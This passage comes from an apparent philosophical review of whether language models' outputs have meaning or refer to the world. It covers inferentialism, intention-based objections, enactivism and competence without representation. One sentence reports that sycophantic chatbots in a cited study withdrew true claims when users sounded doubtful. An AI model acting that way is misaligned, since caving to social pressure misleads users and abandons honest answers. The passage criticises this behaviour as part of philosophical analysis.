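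*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* goes further by treating truth and reference as parts of linguistic practice rather than relations that exist outside language. If this is right, there is no separate connection between words and things to look for, so the grounding problem as Harnad posed it does not need solving.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that only a few words, such as "and", get their whole meaning from inferences. The relations between "Perth", "Adelaide" and "Sydney" might fit other things as well as they fit the cities. Leighton could answer that people in the same practice visit these cities and correct one another's mistakes about them, which limits what the names can mean. That seems reasonable, but it relies on what people do as well as on the inferences the model has learned.

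Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that inferences are enough to give even "and" its meaning. Some electronic circuits output a high voltage only when both inputs are high, just as a sentence with "and" is true only when both its parts are true, but these circuits don't mean "and". They conclude that this pattern gives "and" its meaning only if the parts that "and" joins already have meaning.

Pretraining can supply many of the inferences that Leighton's theory needs. RLHF would have to teach a model to respond properly to challenges, which the sycophantic chatbots in Sharma and colleagues' study often failed to do. A model that withdraws a true claim because someone sounds doubtful is reacting to the person when it has been given no reason to change its answer.

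### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs have no literal meaning at all:

1. What someone produces has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if she has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models can't plausibly have these attitudes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye first support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. They think most people would call her statement false, so her intention helps determine what "bat" meant. They then argue more generally that any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one she is using.

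Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to what a speaker says or does, so the intentions needn't be conscious plans. For example, Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and what she means by "bat" depends on which concept leads her to say it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. Software splits text into tokens according to how often strings of letters occur, without regard to meaning. The token "bat" has the same vector in both senses. Training teaches models to predict tokens from start to finish, and a model's choice of the next token is partly random. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think readers find the outputs meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced them. They call this ersatz meaning and think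 it often helps people learn something true.

Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. The vector for "bat" is the same for the animal and the baseball bat only before the first layer, so the model's later activations for the two can differ. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also treat human feedback as choosing the correct continuation for the model to predict, but RLHF doesn't give the model a text to match.

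They also imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model would learn the same parameters from English* text as from English text if the statistics were the same, but they rarely would be. If "dog" meant teapot and nothing else changed, few people would write that a dog had wagged its tail. The meanings of many words would have to change together to preserve the old patterns. The example still shows that patterns alone don't determine meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this because their theory also relies on the words' history.

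The second premise also depends on whether any of a model's states represent anything, which is the question Coelho Mollo and Millière are trying to answer. If an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to an output, a model can have such intentions only if it has internal representations. If pretraining or RLHF produced a state that was about Canberra and led the model to write "Canberra", the model would meet an important part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's standard, though perhaps not all of it, because they also expect a speaker to have a system of concepts that matches the expressions she understands.

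Intentions can't explain how internal states first come to have content, since an intention to talk about bats is already about bats. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a theory of basic content is circular if it appeals to states that already have meaning. This is a good reason not to require an intention behind every state that refers, but it doesn't refute the first premise, which is about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that words do get their meaning from beliefs, desires and intentions.

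### Encounters before words

Enactivists hold that a mind is connected to the world through a living organism's interactions with its surroundings. Cojocariu builds on Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who argue that minds without language can be directed at the world without having content. A cat stalking a mouse tracks the mouse's position and speed, but on this view the cat needs no internal state that could be true or false.

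For Cojocariu, a child learns to refer to cats in a fixed order. She first encounters cats, then connects the word "cat" with those encounters, and later learns to use it in general statements such as "Cats are mammals". She refers to cats, in his full sense, when she can coordinate these two uses. His objection to both routes is:

1. Reference requires someone to coordinate public language with experience from her own encounters.
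2. These encounters have to come first. They happen one after another, from her own place in the world, and they matter to her.
3. Pretraining and RLHF provide only text and judgements about text.

Neither kind of training could therefore produce reference. At most, Cojocariu argues, RLHF lets a model borrow its raters' connection to the world.

The demand that a theory not presuppose minds with content is a weaker objection to Cojocariu than to a theory based on intentions, because he says the first encounters have no content. But he still has to explain how those encounters help produce words that can be true or false. He says content emerges when experience becomes coordinated with public language, which explains when content appears but not why. Selected functions at least provide a standard that a state can fail to meet.

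The first premise also needs an exception for words such as "uranium", which most people learn without encountering uranium. Cojocariu could allow this exception as long as the speaker has encountered some other things, much as Harnad requires some words to be grounded directly. He would then need to explain why a speaker can inherit reference for "uranium" from other people while a model can't inherit it for any word.

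One of his examples is a photograph of a cat. The photograph preserves the arrangement of the scene and has the right causal history, but he says it doesn't refer to the cat. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree, because they require a system to use the information a state carries, and a camera that merely stores a photograph doesn't use it to guide anything.

Cojocariu also reports that language models' vectors for sentences describing encounters, such as "The dog jumped onto the couch", form tighter clusters than those for general statements, such as "Dogs are social animals". He interprets this as a trace of the writers' experience. The result supports a claim both sides accept, that text carries information about how people deal with the world, but it doesn't show whether a model's states refer.

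Cojocariu thinks training on large batches of data differs from living through a series of encounters, so adding more text, better raters or a camera wouldn't satisfy him. A system would have to learn in another way, and what it encountered would have to matter to it.

### Competence without world-directed states

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) argues that a system can understand the world without having states directed at it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can refer to the world even if the model understands nothing. These two claims are compatible, since both separate reference from understanding.

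Suppose a chatbot's states track only what vets believe about greyhounds. Vets are usually right about greyhounds' coats, so the chatbot will still recommend a jacket in the snow. RLHF could make it more competent by bringing its answers closer to informed people's beliefs, even if training never selected any of its states for tracking coats. Pretraining could do the same by teaching it what informed people write.

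If this is right, a chatbot's good advice isn't enough to show that its states refer to greyhounds. Greyhounds' coats would still help explain why the advice works, because the vets' beliefs depend on them. Without world-directed states, the chatbot should give worse advice mainly where informed people share a false belief.
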